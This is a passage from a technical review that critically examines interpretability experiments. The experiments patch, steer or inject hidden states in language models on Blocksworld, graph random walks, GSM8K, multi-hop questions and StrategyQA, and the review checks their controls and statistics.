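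The gap might still arise entirely because shuffled vectors hurt performance, since the scale factor also multiplies the error in a wrong vector by 10 or 20. The single-vector run could serve as a neutral reference. If matched vectors beat it, they supply information that the model uses, and if they only equal it, the whole gap comes from misleading labels. Kharlapenko and colleagues report only the difference between matched and shuffled runs, which is evidence that the model is sensitive to the vectors' content but not that it benefits from it.

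### Subtracting the refined vectors

Negative steering does the opposite, removing what distinguishes an action such as "attack" from the others. If the model relies on this information, accuracy should fall. The experimenters collected centred in-naming vectors at token 4,000, when the representations had nearly converged, and subtracted them from the states of the matching words. They edited layers 10 to 20 in one version and layers 10 to 30 in the other.

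Subtracting the matched vectors reduced performance more than subtracting shuffled ones, by 2.3 ± 0.99 percentage points with end layer 20 and 2.9 ± 1.06 points with end layer 30. The appendix calls the control "random" when reporting these figures, but the experiment's description specifies shuffled vectors. If the ± values are standard errors over 14 namings, as in the injection experiment, the two-tailed p-values are about 0.04 and 0.02.

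The main text reports only the 2.9-point result, "with optimal layer selection". Choosing the better of two results inflates it, though not by much here. If the two measurements were independent, with standard errors near 1 and equal true effects, the larger would be about 0.6 points too high on average. They share layers 10 to 20, so the inflation is probably smaller. The lower p-value stays below 0.05 even when doubled to allow for the choice. The selection is much milder than in the table of best gains by naming. Because the layers overlap, the second result also does not independently confirm the first.

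On these numbers, negative steering gives stronger statistical evidence than the injection did. The difference is harder to interpret, because subtracting a wrong vector has effects of its own. In the two-dimensional example, an action with the average state (11, 4) has the centred vector (1, 0), and the other three have (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Subtracting the matched vector gives (10, 4), the common mean, so the state no longer identifies the action. Subtracting (−1, 0) gives (12, 4), which doubles the state's distance from the mean. Subtracting (0, 2) gives (11, 2), which leaves the first coordinate unchanged but moves the state towards the fourth action.

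The shuffled edit strengthens the correct component by a third, averaged over the three wrong vectors. This holds for any four vectors that sum to zero, whatever their lengths. So part of the 2.9 points could come from the control keeping the action recognisable or even making it clearer. The paper does not report how far either version fell below the unedited runs.

The subtractions also accumulate. Each layer adds to a running sum, so a vector subtracted after layer 10 is still missing after layer 11, where the next edit subtracts a similar one. If each edit subtracts the full vector, the second pushes the state past the neutral point, and by layer 20 the state may have moved far in the opposite direction. Such edits test whether pushing the state away from its refined form does damage. Setting the component along the action's vector to its average value in each layer would test removal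 alone.

### A base model on the same traces

QwQ-32B's base model forms similar representations when given QwQ-32B's traces. Kharlapenko and colleagues found the same pattern in Seed-OSS-36B, where the base version converged only slightly more slowly than the instruction-tuned one. Forming these representations therefore does not require reinforcement learning on reasoning.

Injecting refined vectors into QwQ-32B's base model, however, brought no noticeable gain. This is weak evidence that the model can't use the vectors, because it broke down on such long contexts. A model that can't write the remaining thousands of tokens coherently won't produce a valid plan, and editing its representation of "attack" won't change that. A fairer test would be to ask a short question after the trace, such as whether "attack" is allowed on a block with another on top.

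Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that reasoning models differ from base models in that they produce the long context needed to use the adapted representations. That can't be the full explanation, because the base model in this experiment was given such a context and still couldn't continue from it.

### Representations formed from random walks

The method of averaging a word's hidden states comes from *ICLR* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models represent words whose roles come entirely from the context. The researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the words along a random walk over it. Llama-3.1-8B received only this list of words and had to predict the next one. A prediction counted as valid if it was a neighbour of the current word on the grid.

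As the walk grew longer, the averaged states of the 16 words rearranged themselves into the shape of the grid. Park and colleagues tracked this with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply, and Park and colleagues inferred that the new arrangement lets the model do the task.

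The main directions along which the word averages differ (the principal components) serve roughly as coordinates on the graph. The experimenters also ran a preliminary intervention in which they changed the last word's state so that its first two or three coordinates matched those of another word, the target. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target. They did this for every possible target in 1,000 contexts.

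| Edit to the last word's state | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| Two coordinates | 61% | 57% |
| Three coordinates | 77% | 68% |

These effects are far larger than any in the Blocksworld experiments, partly because the experimenters measured the next token, before the model could recover. Park and colleagues claim only that the components have some causal role.

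A rival explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) attributes the model's accuracy to attention heads that look up earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what followed, which requires no map of the grid. In a random walk, any word that followed the current one before is a valid answer. Disabling the heads in these circuits substantially lowered accuracy, but the grid pattern in the hidden states survived when only the copying heads were disabled. The pattern could be a by-product of other heads in the circuit, which mix the previous word's state into the current one. Since the previous word is always a neighbour, neighbouring words end up with similar average states. A single round of mixing turned random vectors into a recognisable grid.

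The same worry applies to Blocksworld. Sentences about actions have a similar structure in every naming, so words for the same action tend to appear in similar surroundings. Some of the similarity between "attack" and "illuminate" could come from this, but it would not by itself explain why shuffling the vectors lowers accuracy.

Later experiments suggest that copying is only part of the mechanism. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on either a grid or a ring and computed the average difference between its states on the two graphs. Adding this vector at the last position of a ring walk moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards grid neighbours, while random vectors of equal length and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. They conclude that copying and a representation of the graph work together. They also transferred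 the preference almost completely by patching the last position in late layers, but patching that late comes close to copying the donor's prediction.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tested a model on transitions that had never occurred. The walk followed a hidden grid, and each point produced one of four words at random. The model gave higher scores to words from neighbouring points even when the pair of words was new, so copying earlier pairs can't explain the result.

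### Two tasks that require the learned structure

When a model predicts the next step of a walk, it uses the representations in the setting where they formed. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* tests whether they remain useful for a different task. The paper calls a representation inert if it is readable but has no causal effect on the response. The experiments used three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

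The first task changes only where the walk appears. In one condition, the walk is part of the model's own reply, which the model continues. In the other, the walk is in the user's message and the model has to start a new reply, so a few formatting tokens separate the walk from the next word. The models reliably gave a valid word in the first condition but struggled in the second, and longer walks did not help. The representations during the walk were as good in the second condition as in the first, if anything slightly better.

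The second task, adaptive world modeling, requires the model to infer something about the structure. After the walk, the model is given examples that map each word to the one a fixed number of steps away, such as two rows down, and must apply the rule to a new word. All the open-weight models did poorly. Their best results were about 40%, on the 4 × 4 grid with one-step and two-step rules. For one-step rules, picking a random neighbour from the walk gives 33%.

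The two-step result is also weak evidence that the models used the grid, even though words two rows apart never follow each other in the walk. The six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so only three words are left as possible answers, and guessing among them would also give 33%.

When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75% on the 4 × 4 grid, so difficulty with inferring the rule can't account for all of their failures. The hidden states also reflected the grid less faithfully for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk, so the structure may have been missing at the positions where the model needed it. The study did not intervene on hidden states, so it can't rule out that the structure was available and the model didn't use it. Injecting the states from the walk into the example words would distinguish these explanations.

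Model size and the form of the context also seem to matter. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) stated a scrambled order of the weekdays as a rule, with no walk to learn it from, then replaced one day's activation with another's. In the larger models they studied, up to 31 billion parameters, the answer cleanly changed to the day that followed the substituted day in the new order. The effect weakened or reversed in smaller models, although small and base models still formed a rough version of the new order. They therefore warn against assuming that findings from small models carry over to large ones. Their patching test was small, with two scrambled orders and 42 pairs of days for each model.

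### Whether long reasoning closes the gap

Judging by the second task, long reasoning narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which all write a chain of thought before answering. Some did much better than the open-weight models on lines with one-step and two-step rules. Their accuracy fell sharply on grids. These are 2025 models, and their successors may do better.

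The experimenters then shortened or removed the reasoning in the Gemini models. Limiting Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its accuracy on both tasks, as expected if reasoning helps. Flash can answer without any reasoning and often did better without it, most clearly when predicting the next word on a line. The team speculates that without a reasoning trace the model has to rely on its hidden states, which may be more accurate than a faulty written analysis.

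Both Gemini models reached ceiling accuracy when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word. They could usually tell that a walk came from a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid, but the grader accepted any mention of the right grid, even if the model had put the words in the wrong places. Their main difficulty was therefore working out the layout. If a model wrote the correct layout in its reasoning trace, later steps would get the same help as they would from a prompt that included it.

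QwQ-32B solved the random-string version of Blocksworld in much this way, translating the strings back into ordinary action names in its trace. Once a translation is in the text, a model can attend to it when generating later tokens, so overwriting the hidden states for the random strings may have little effect on its performance.

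## One reasoning state patched into a direct-answer prompt

In the Blocksworld experiments, the model could draw on thousands of unedited tokens, so the contribution of any one edit was hard to isolate. Mehrafarin and colleagues avoid this problem by using a direct-answer run that has no reasoning trace and receives only one hidden state from a worked solution.

### The two prompts and the patch

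The problems come from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions with 1,319 test items. In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day. The instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions under two prompts. The donor prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the recipient prompt asked for only the final number, with the instruction "Do not show steps."

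| Model | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, chain of thought | Problems with at least one successful patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8% | 89.2% | 99.7% |

The experimenters saved the state of every token in the trace at every second layer and at the last layer. They then replaced the state at the last position of the direct-answer prompt with one saved state at a time, at the same layer, and let the model write up to 400 tokens. They chose the last position because patches there lowered the probability of the original answer the most in a trial on 64 questions, which did not measure whether patches improved the answers.

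The prompt still includes the instruction not to show steps, but the patched model can write them out anyway, and 400 tokens is enough for a full solution to most of these problems. A patched run can therefore succeed either because the donor state contained the solution or because the state led the model to work the problem out in writing.

### What the 99.5% counts

The figures in the last column count a problem as recovered if any one of its patches leads to the correct answer. A trace of 150 tokens, patched at 16 layers, gives 2,400 attempts, and many of the traces were longer than that. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts would be

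$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $N = 2400$ attempts and a success rate of $p = 0.002$, the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.998^{2400}$, or about 99%. Even at $p = 0.001$, it would be 91%.

Neighbouring tokens and layers often produce the same output, so patches aren't independent and the real figure would rise more slowly. The actual success rate per patch is also about a hundred times higher than 0.2%. But a measure that gives 99% even when the effect is very weak can't show that an effect is strong.

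Some successes could also be lucky guesses, since many GSM8K answers are small whole numbers. In one of the paper's examples, James buys birthday candles for two sons, one aged 12 and the other four years younger. After a patch from the word "pack", the model wrote only "12." This is the correct cost in dollars, but 12 also appears in the question, and the model showed no working to indicate how it got the number.

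This way of counting also affects a comparison of output lengths. When Mehrafarin and colleagues kept only outputs shorter than 50 tokens, each quarter of LLaMA's traces still contained a working patch for more than 94% of problems, while the ordinary step-by-step run solved none. They conclude that a single state can elicit a short, correct solution when the full trace would exceed the limit. That is true of the best patch, but they are comparing the best of several hundred patched runs with one unpatched run.

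### Success rates per patch

The success rate per patch is more informative. It is the share of patches that led to the correct answer on each problem, averaged over problems. A patch with no effect would succeed on exactly the problems the direct-answer run already solves, so direct accuracy is the natural baseline.

| Patches from | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No patch (direct answer) | 8.7% | 19.8% |
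| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| First quarter of the trace | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Second quarter | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| Third quarter | 24.9% | 27.4% |
| Last quarter | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Entities, such as "Janet" or "ducks" | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Numbers outside calculations, such as a stated final answer | 32.3% | 17.6% |
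| Results of a calculation | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Inputs to a calculation | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| Punctuation | 16.1% | 22.0% |

Patches succeeded 26% of the time in LLaMA and 29% in Qwen, averaged over the four quarters. The LLaMA rate is three times the model's direct accuracy, but the Qwen rate is only 9 percentage points above Qwen's. The best single layers were layer 17 in LLaMA, at 32.7%, and the last layer in Qwen, at 35.3%. In Qwen, patches from the inputs and results of calculations did worse than no patch.

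Success fell from the first quarter of the reasoning to the last, and states taken from verbs worked better than states taken from the results of calculations. If the states helped because they contained a growing solution, later states should have helped more than earlier ones, and states from calculation results should have worked well. Mehrafarin and colleagues infer that the model encodes the most useful information early and in broad contextual representations, not in the mathematical symbols.

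They also restricted the search to a single location. The best location gave the correct answer on 71% to 80% of problems under the longer output limits. Picking the best of many locations inflates this figure only slightly. On 1,319 problems, its standard error would be about 1.2 points, so the luckiest of a few thousand equally good locations would gain only about 4 points. The counting method therefore can't explain this result, and one well-placed state is enough to make a run that usually fails usually succeed. The rate is still below ordinary chain-of-thought accuracy, as one would expect if the state only started the model reasoning step by step.

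### The random control and the missing one

The random control, in which 20.7% of successful patches still worked, covered only 100 of LLaMA's questions.

Part of this 20.7% may come from problems that LLaMA can answer directly. On those problems, a patch succeeds whenever it leaves the answer unchanged. If 70% of real patches did so, these problems would account for about 23% of all successful patches (0.087 × 0.7 / 0.264), and many random vectors would also leave those answers unchanged. Reporting the control separately for problems that the direct run gets wrong would show how often a random vector corrects a wrong answer.

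The control also doesn't show what share of problems random vectors would recover, which is the comparison the 99.5% needs. At the average success rate, a problem with 2,400 patches has about 630 that work. If a fifth of those also worked with random vectors, there would be an average of about 130 random successes per problem. These may be concentrated in a few easy problems, but if they were spread evenly, random vectors would recover nearly every problem too.

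Random vectors also can't show whether a state's useful content is specific to the problem. Testing that would require a control that patches in a state from the trace of a different question, and neither the main text nor the appendices include one.

Suppose the donor state comes from the word "find" in a solution about pears, and the recipient question is about bamboo. If the patch works as well as one from the bamboo trace, the benefit can't come from information about the bamboo solution. A lower success rate would be harder to interpret, because facts about pears might confuse the model. The flip-to-donor rate, which is how often the model gives the answer to the pear question, would help distinguish these explanations.

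### A solution or a switch into written reasoning

Without that control, the best evidence is what the model wrote after each patch. Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted LLaMA's outputs by type. The shares below are averages over the four quarters of the trace.

| Output after the patch | Share of patched runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning in words | 15% | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 18% | 51.8% |
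| One abbreviated step | 7% | 36.6% |
| A bare answer | 40% | 10.8% |
| Text without an answer, noise or nothing | 19% | 0% to 3% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that the model wrote at least some working in about 83% of successful patches. In most successes, then, it disregarded the instruction to answer directly and computed the answer in text.

The bare answers are a better test of whether the donor state contained the solution, because if it did, the model should often be able to give the number immediately. When the model gave a bare answer after a patch from the first, second or third quarter, it was right 9.1%, 8.4% and 8.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% without a patch. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, since the problems on which a patched model still gives a bare answer may be harder than average. Even so, there is no sign that these states gave the model an answer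 it could use directly.

Patches from the last quarter of the trace are an exception, with 15.3% of bare answers correct. By then the model has usually computed the answer and may be about to state it, so some of these states probably transfer a finished answer. The 32.3% success rate for LLaMA's free-standing numbers is consistent with this. Mehrafarin and colleagues attribute that rate to how often such numbers occur with the final answer.

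Output type also explains most of the decline in success over the trace, because later states less often get the model to write out its reasoning. After a patch from the first quarter of the trace, 21.9% of outputs were full reasoning and 32.9% were bare answers. After a patch from the last quarter, the shares were 9.8% and 48.6%. If last-quarter patches had produced the first-quarter mix of outputs but kept their own success rate for each type, their overall success rate would have been about 30% instead of 22%, closing about three quarters of the gap between the two quarters.

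Mehrafarin and colleagues think output type only partly explains whether a patch succeeds. Among runs that wrote full reasoning, patches from verbs and entities succeeded more often than patches from numbers, and first-quarter patches succeeded more often than last-quarter ones (67% versus 56%). They propose that the form of the output determines whether the model starts to reason, and that the information in the state determines whether the reasoning succeeds.

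The difference within full reasoning is evidence of more than a simple switch, but the patched states need not carry the solution. A run that opens with "find" starts at the beginning, so it is more likely to reach the right answer than a run that opens with a number from the middle of a calculation and skips the steps that explain it. This would be true even if neither state contained any part of the answer.

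The same argument applies to problems that the ordinary trace got wrong. LLaMA had 211 such problems, and at least one patch succeeded on all but six. The paper's titular claim that the solution is in the hidden states rests largely on this finding. But each patch that triggers written reasoning also gives the model another attempt along a slightly different path, and a model that solves 85% of problems on one attempt will solve many of the rest at least once in a few thousand attempts.

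One printed example shows a fresh attempt of this kind. The question asks how many pieces of fruit George has if he has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. In the original trace, the model converted 145% to 0.145 and got 229. With the state from the word "find" in that trace patched in, the model wrote that it needed 45% of 200, computed 90, and reached the correct total of 490. The new text contains the whole calculation, so the patched state didn't need to contain it.

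Successful patches were also rarer in wrong traces, where they made up 12.6% of patches on average. A randomly chosen correct trace has an 82% chance of having a higher share of successful patches than a randomly chosen wrong one. Mehrafarin and colleagues take this as a sign that wrong traces contain sparser information. Differences in problem difficulty would produce the same pattern, because a model that gets a problem wrong on one attempt is more likely to get it wrong on the next.

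### One changed token

At the last layer, the argument for a switch doesn't depend on statistics. A patch there can act only through the next token, which here is the first token of the answer. The experimenters had the model always choose the most probable token, so the prompt and that first token determine everything after it. A last-layer patch therefore has the same effect as typing the first token of the answer for the model.

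In Qwen, patching at this layer gives the highest success rate, even though the patch transfers a single word and patches at other layers could transfer much more.

The paper's examples suggest how one word can have this effect. After a last-layer patch from "increases", the model began "increases the value of the house to $200,000" and went on to the correct profit. Once the output starts with a verb, a bare number no longer follows naturally, and the model has to finish the sentence. In five of the ten examples, the patch is at layer 13 or deeper, and all five outputs begin with the word that labels the patch. This suggests that the state saved for a word is the one the model used to predict that word. None of the five outputs from shallower patches begins that way.

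In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) found the same mechanism without copying any states. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct maths answers, to train vectors that they added to the hidden states of otherwise unchanged models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and a fully trained one. It mainly made the model more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt instead of using the vector raised accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain.

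The pattern was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the two models in the GSM8K study. The last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step" and closed only a modest part of the gap. When the most probable token was always chosen, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbs every later token.

This mechanism may not apply to the middle layers, where LLaMA's patches worked best. Sinii and colleagues measured the average change that each layer's vector caused in Qwen's final hidden state. The changes from all the other layers were similar to one another (cosine similarity of at least 0.75) but much less similar to the change from the last layer's vector (around 0.21). The second-to-last layer's vector also made "To" more likely, but it favoured words for steps in a process, such as "calculations" over "solution", and gave a larger gain. So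 a state injected at layer 17 may do more than choose the first word, but it could do so without containing the solution to the problem.

### How much an opening can do

An opening that contains nothing about the problem can greatly raise a model's accuracy. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) fixed the first two tokens of a model's response and let the model write the rest. For the base model Olmo-3-7B, a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay", raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 42% to 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. Qwen3-14B rose from 72% to 87% when its responses started with "Alright" and a comma.

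Longer responses were part of the result but not all of it. With the "Okay" opening, Olmo's average response grew from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. But some other openings produced roughly twice as many tokens as "Okay" and scored below the unedited model. When Wang and colleagues cut off all responses at the same length, the version with "Okay" scored higher at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more.

The effect comes from what followed the word in training, so even a word unrelated to mathematics can become a signal for careful reasoning. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained the model on it. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unaltered data. "Okay" gave 38.3% in the same retrained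 model.

The word's position also matters. Inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph of Olmo's response gave 69% to 71% accuracy, but inserting it at the third to sixth paragraph gave 23% to 30%, below the 38% without it. An intervention at the start can determine how the model approaches the whole problem, while the same word later on interrupts an approach already under way. The GSM8K patches went in at the last position of the prompt, which is as early as an intervention can be without changing the question.

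These were base models with no instruction to answer at once, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the GSM8K prompt, where an opening has to overcome that instruction. But switching to written reasoning can also raise accuracy more in the direct-answer run. LLaMA scores 8.7% without written steps and 84.6% with them, so a patch that only restored step-by-step reasoning could account for an improvement of up to 76 points.

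A simple experiment would measure how much of the patch's effect comes from the first token the patched run produces. For each patch, one could start an unpatched direct-answer run with that token and compare the two runs' success rates. At the last layer, the rates must match. At layer 17, any advantage of the patched run would come from what the state contributed beyond that token. Patching in donor states from other questions as well would then show whether this extra contribution was about the problem or only about how to approach it. Experiments that transfer sparse features between runs need the same two comparisons.

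### Back-patching as a precursor

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to correct a model's answers using its own hidden states, without any written reasoning. Each question required two facts in sequence. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, before it can name his spouse, Yoko Ono.

A model may have learned both facts and still fail to combine them. Using Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model describe it in words, Biran and colleagues found that "John Lennon" usually became readable in early layers, at the word "Imagine". The final answer became readable in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. In most of the models, this first step happened in somewhat later layers on questions the model got wrong. They reasoned that the model sometimes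 resolves the first fact too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the knowledge needed for the second.

Back-patching tests this by moving a state from a later layer to an earlier one at the same position, so that the early layers can process it. The experimenters tried it on questions where the model knew both facts but gave the wrong final answer, patching separately at the end of the first fact ("Imagine") and at the last word of the prompt.

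| Model | Wrongly answered questions | Corrected by a patch at the end of the first fact | Corrected by a patch at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

These figures count a question as corrected if any pair of source and target layers leads to the right answer, just as the GSM8K recovery rate counts any successful patch. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.13% per pair would produce the 47.2% for LLaMA 3 8B. The 80-layer model has 3,160 pairs, which gives it many more chances to correct each question.

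The method also kept 100% of previously correct answers, but the scoring almost guarantees this, because a question counts as correct if any pair of layers gives the right answer. A patch between neighbouring layers changes little, so on nearly any question some pair will leave a correct answer unchanged. Biran and colleagues accept that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

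Luck is less plausible here than for GSM8K, because a disturbed model is more likely to produce a small whole number by accident than the name "Yoko Ono". In LLaMA 2 13B, successes at the last word were also more common when the state came from an upper layer and went into a lower one, as the proposed explanation predicts. But these patches also cross the most layers, so they may produce the widest range of guesses. Counting successes with random vectors over the same pairs of layers would provide a baseline for the rates in the table.

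Later work has questioned the explanation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions that need up to four facts and found that the final answer can become readable before the intermediate facts. On four-fact questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, at the last word, while the first intermediate fact appeared at layer 5.6, at the end of the question's subject. That order is incompatible with a model that works through the facts one at a time from lower to higher layers.

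Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. If so, a model could answer each part of a question correctly on its own but fail the whole question because it doesn't recall a fact strongly enough in that context or doesn't select it. Back-patching could still help under this account by sending a richer state through the recall layers a second time, so its success wouldn't show that the model had completed the first step too late.

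The challenge applies mainly to longer chains. Liu and colleagues observed no inversion on two-fact questions, the only kind that Biran's team studied. On these questions, the intermediate fact appeared in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1.

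## Features and states exchanged between runs with and without reasoning

The GSM8K experiment replaced a whole hidden state, so it couldn't show which part of the state had the effect. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, split hidden states into separate features and moved only some of them from a run with reasoning examples into a run without those examples. Other researchers have overwritten a run's reasoning with states from a run that had none.

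### Sparse features in a plain run

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, called features, and to rebuild the state from that list. Training penalises large feature values, so most features are zero for any one input. The few active ones tend to be easier to interpret than the original numbers.

Chen and colleagues used two open base models, Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-2.8B (32 layers), and up to 1,000 GSM8K problems. The donor prompt contained three worked examples followed by the problem, and the recipient prompt contained only the problem. They saved the hidden state of each prompt's last token after layer 2 and encoded both states as features. They then replaced a set $S$ of features in the plain run and kept the rest:

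$$f_{\text{patch}}[S] = f_{\text{donor}}[S], \qquad f_{\text{patch}}[\bar{S}] = f_{\text{plain}}[\bar{S}]$$

Finally, they decoded the result into a hidden state and ran the remaining layers from it. The set $S$ contained either the $K$ features that differed most between the two runs or, as a control, $K$ random features.

The donor state is saved when the model has just read three solutions to other problems and has not written any reasoning. The experiment can therefore test how reading worked examples affects the model, but not what the model gains by working through the problem itself.

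Moving 20 features raised the log-probability of the correct answer for most problems in Pythia-2.8B. In Pythia-70M, gains and losses were often about equally common, and some of both were large. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of features moved. In the larger model, the gain appeared immediately and then levelled off, and in one version two features were enough for a gain above 3.2. In the smaller model, moving more features brought no gain or made the correct answer less likely.

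The July 2025 preprint calls this difference a "scale threshold", a stronger claim than results from two models can support. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Chen and colleagues call it only a contrast between two scales.

Exchanging random features often worked better than exchanging the features that differed most. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the model's confidence in the correct answer "improves from 1.2 to 4.3". Confidence here is a log-probability, which can't be above zero, so these figures are presumably gains, 1.2 with the top features and 4.3 with random ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features.

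Much of the gain may also come from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction rather than from the moved features. The smaller of the two dictionaries for Pythia-2.8B has about 10,000 features. If 200 of them differed between the runs, a random draw of 20 would miss all of those about two-thirds of the time and move nothing. But every patched state still passes through the autoencoder, and the reconstruction error alone can change the output. Chen and colleagues measure gains against the run before patching. A better baseline would be a run that encodes and decodes the state without swapping any features.

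Another problem is that swapping features makes sense only if the same autoencoder encoded both states, and the published description doesn't make clear whether it did. Chen and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, and feature 17 in one has no particular relation to feature 17 in the other.

### A more probable answer and a correct one

Pythia-2.8B rarely solves GSM8K problems, and Chen and colleagues report no accuracy for it. Log-probability suits such a model because it detects small shifts, but some may have little to do with solving the problem.

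A gain of 3.2 multiplies the answer's probability by about 25. If the right number had a probability of 0.01% before the patch, it has a probability of 0.25% afterwards, so the model will still answer something else almost every time.

The gain may not be specific to the right number. The donor prompt ends with "A:" after three examples in the same format, so the patch may transfer only the expectation that an answer comes next. That would make every number more likely without changing their ranking, and a model that ranked a wrong number first would still give that number. A correct answer is stronger evidence because the model has to rank the right number above all the others.

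Measuring the difference between the scores for the right number and a wrong one would remove this effect. Using a donor prompt whose three examples give the answers without working would also remove it. If features from that prompt raised the log-probability just as much, the gain would not come from reasoning.

### Overwriting the reasoning

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patched in the other direction. Their recipient prompt contains a question, some reasoning and the answer, and their donor prompt leaves out the reasoning. At one layer at a time, they overwrote the states at the reasoning positions with the donor's states and measured how far the log-probability of the answer $y$ fell, counting any rise as zero:

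$$D_{\text{cot}} = \max\left(0,\ \log P(y) - \log P_{\text{patched}}(y)\right)$$

As a control, they applied the same patch to an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning and averaged the fall over several draws, which gives $D_{\text{ctrl}}$. The two falls are combined in what they call the CoT Mediation Index (CMI), and the bypass score is its complement:

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ D_{\text{cot}} - D_{\text{ctrl}})}{D_{\text{cot}} + D_{\text{ctrl}}}, \qquad \text{bypass} = 1 - \text{CMI}$$

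To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, they set the index to zero if the falls add up to less than 0.0001 and keep the denominator at 0.001 or above.

The index measures how specific the damage is to the reasoning positions, not how large it is. Falls of 0.9 and 0.3 give an index of 0.5, and so do falls of 0.009 and 0.003, although in the second case the patch lowers the answer's probability by less than 1%. If both falls are 2, the bypass score is 1, which Sathyanarayanan and colleagues would class as a pure bypass, even though overwriting the reasoning would have cut the answer's probability by 86%.

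The layout of the prompts makes the control weaker than it looks. The question comes first in both prompts, and information flows only forward, so the states at the question's positions are identical in the two runs. A control patch at one of these positions replaces a state with an identical one and changes nothing. If most control patches are at these positions, $D_{\text{ctrl}}$ will be close to zero, and even a very small $D_{\text{cot}}$ can push the index towards 1.

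Sathyanarayanan and colleagues copy states from the donor prompt to the same token positions in the run with reasoning. In the donor prompt, the answer comes almost directly after the question, so the first few reasoning positions can receive states from the answer. This may also lower the index by keeping the answer's probability high. Long reasoning extends past the end of the donor prompt, where there are no matching states to copy, and the described procedure does not cover this case.

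The noise placebo overwrites the reasoning positions with random noise instead of donor states and recomputes the index. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues expect a low value if the index is specific to reasoning, but they report no placebo scores. I think a high value would be just as easy to explain. Noise destroys the reasoning as thoroughly as the donor states do, so a model that depends on those positions should perform worse in both cases.

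### Bypass scores by model and task

Most of the results come from the first 20 questions in a file of StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions whose answers each depend on several facts. The reasoning in these prompts consists of facts and sub-questions from the dataset, plus the phrase "Let's think step by step." A layer counts as active if its average index is above zero.

| Model | Mean CMI | Mean bypass | Active layers |
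|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 0.877 | all 32 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 0.918 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 12, 14–16, 21–31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 0.945 | 0–8, 26, 27 |
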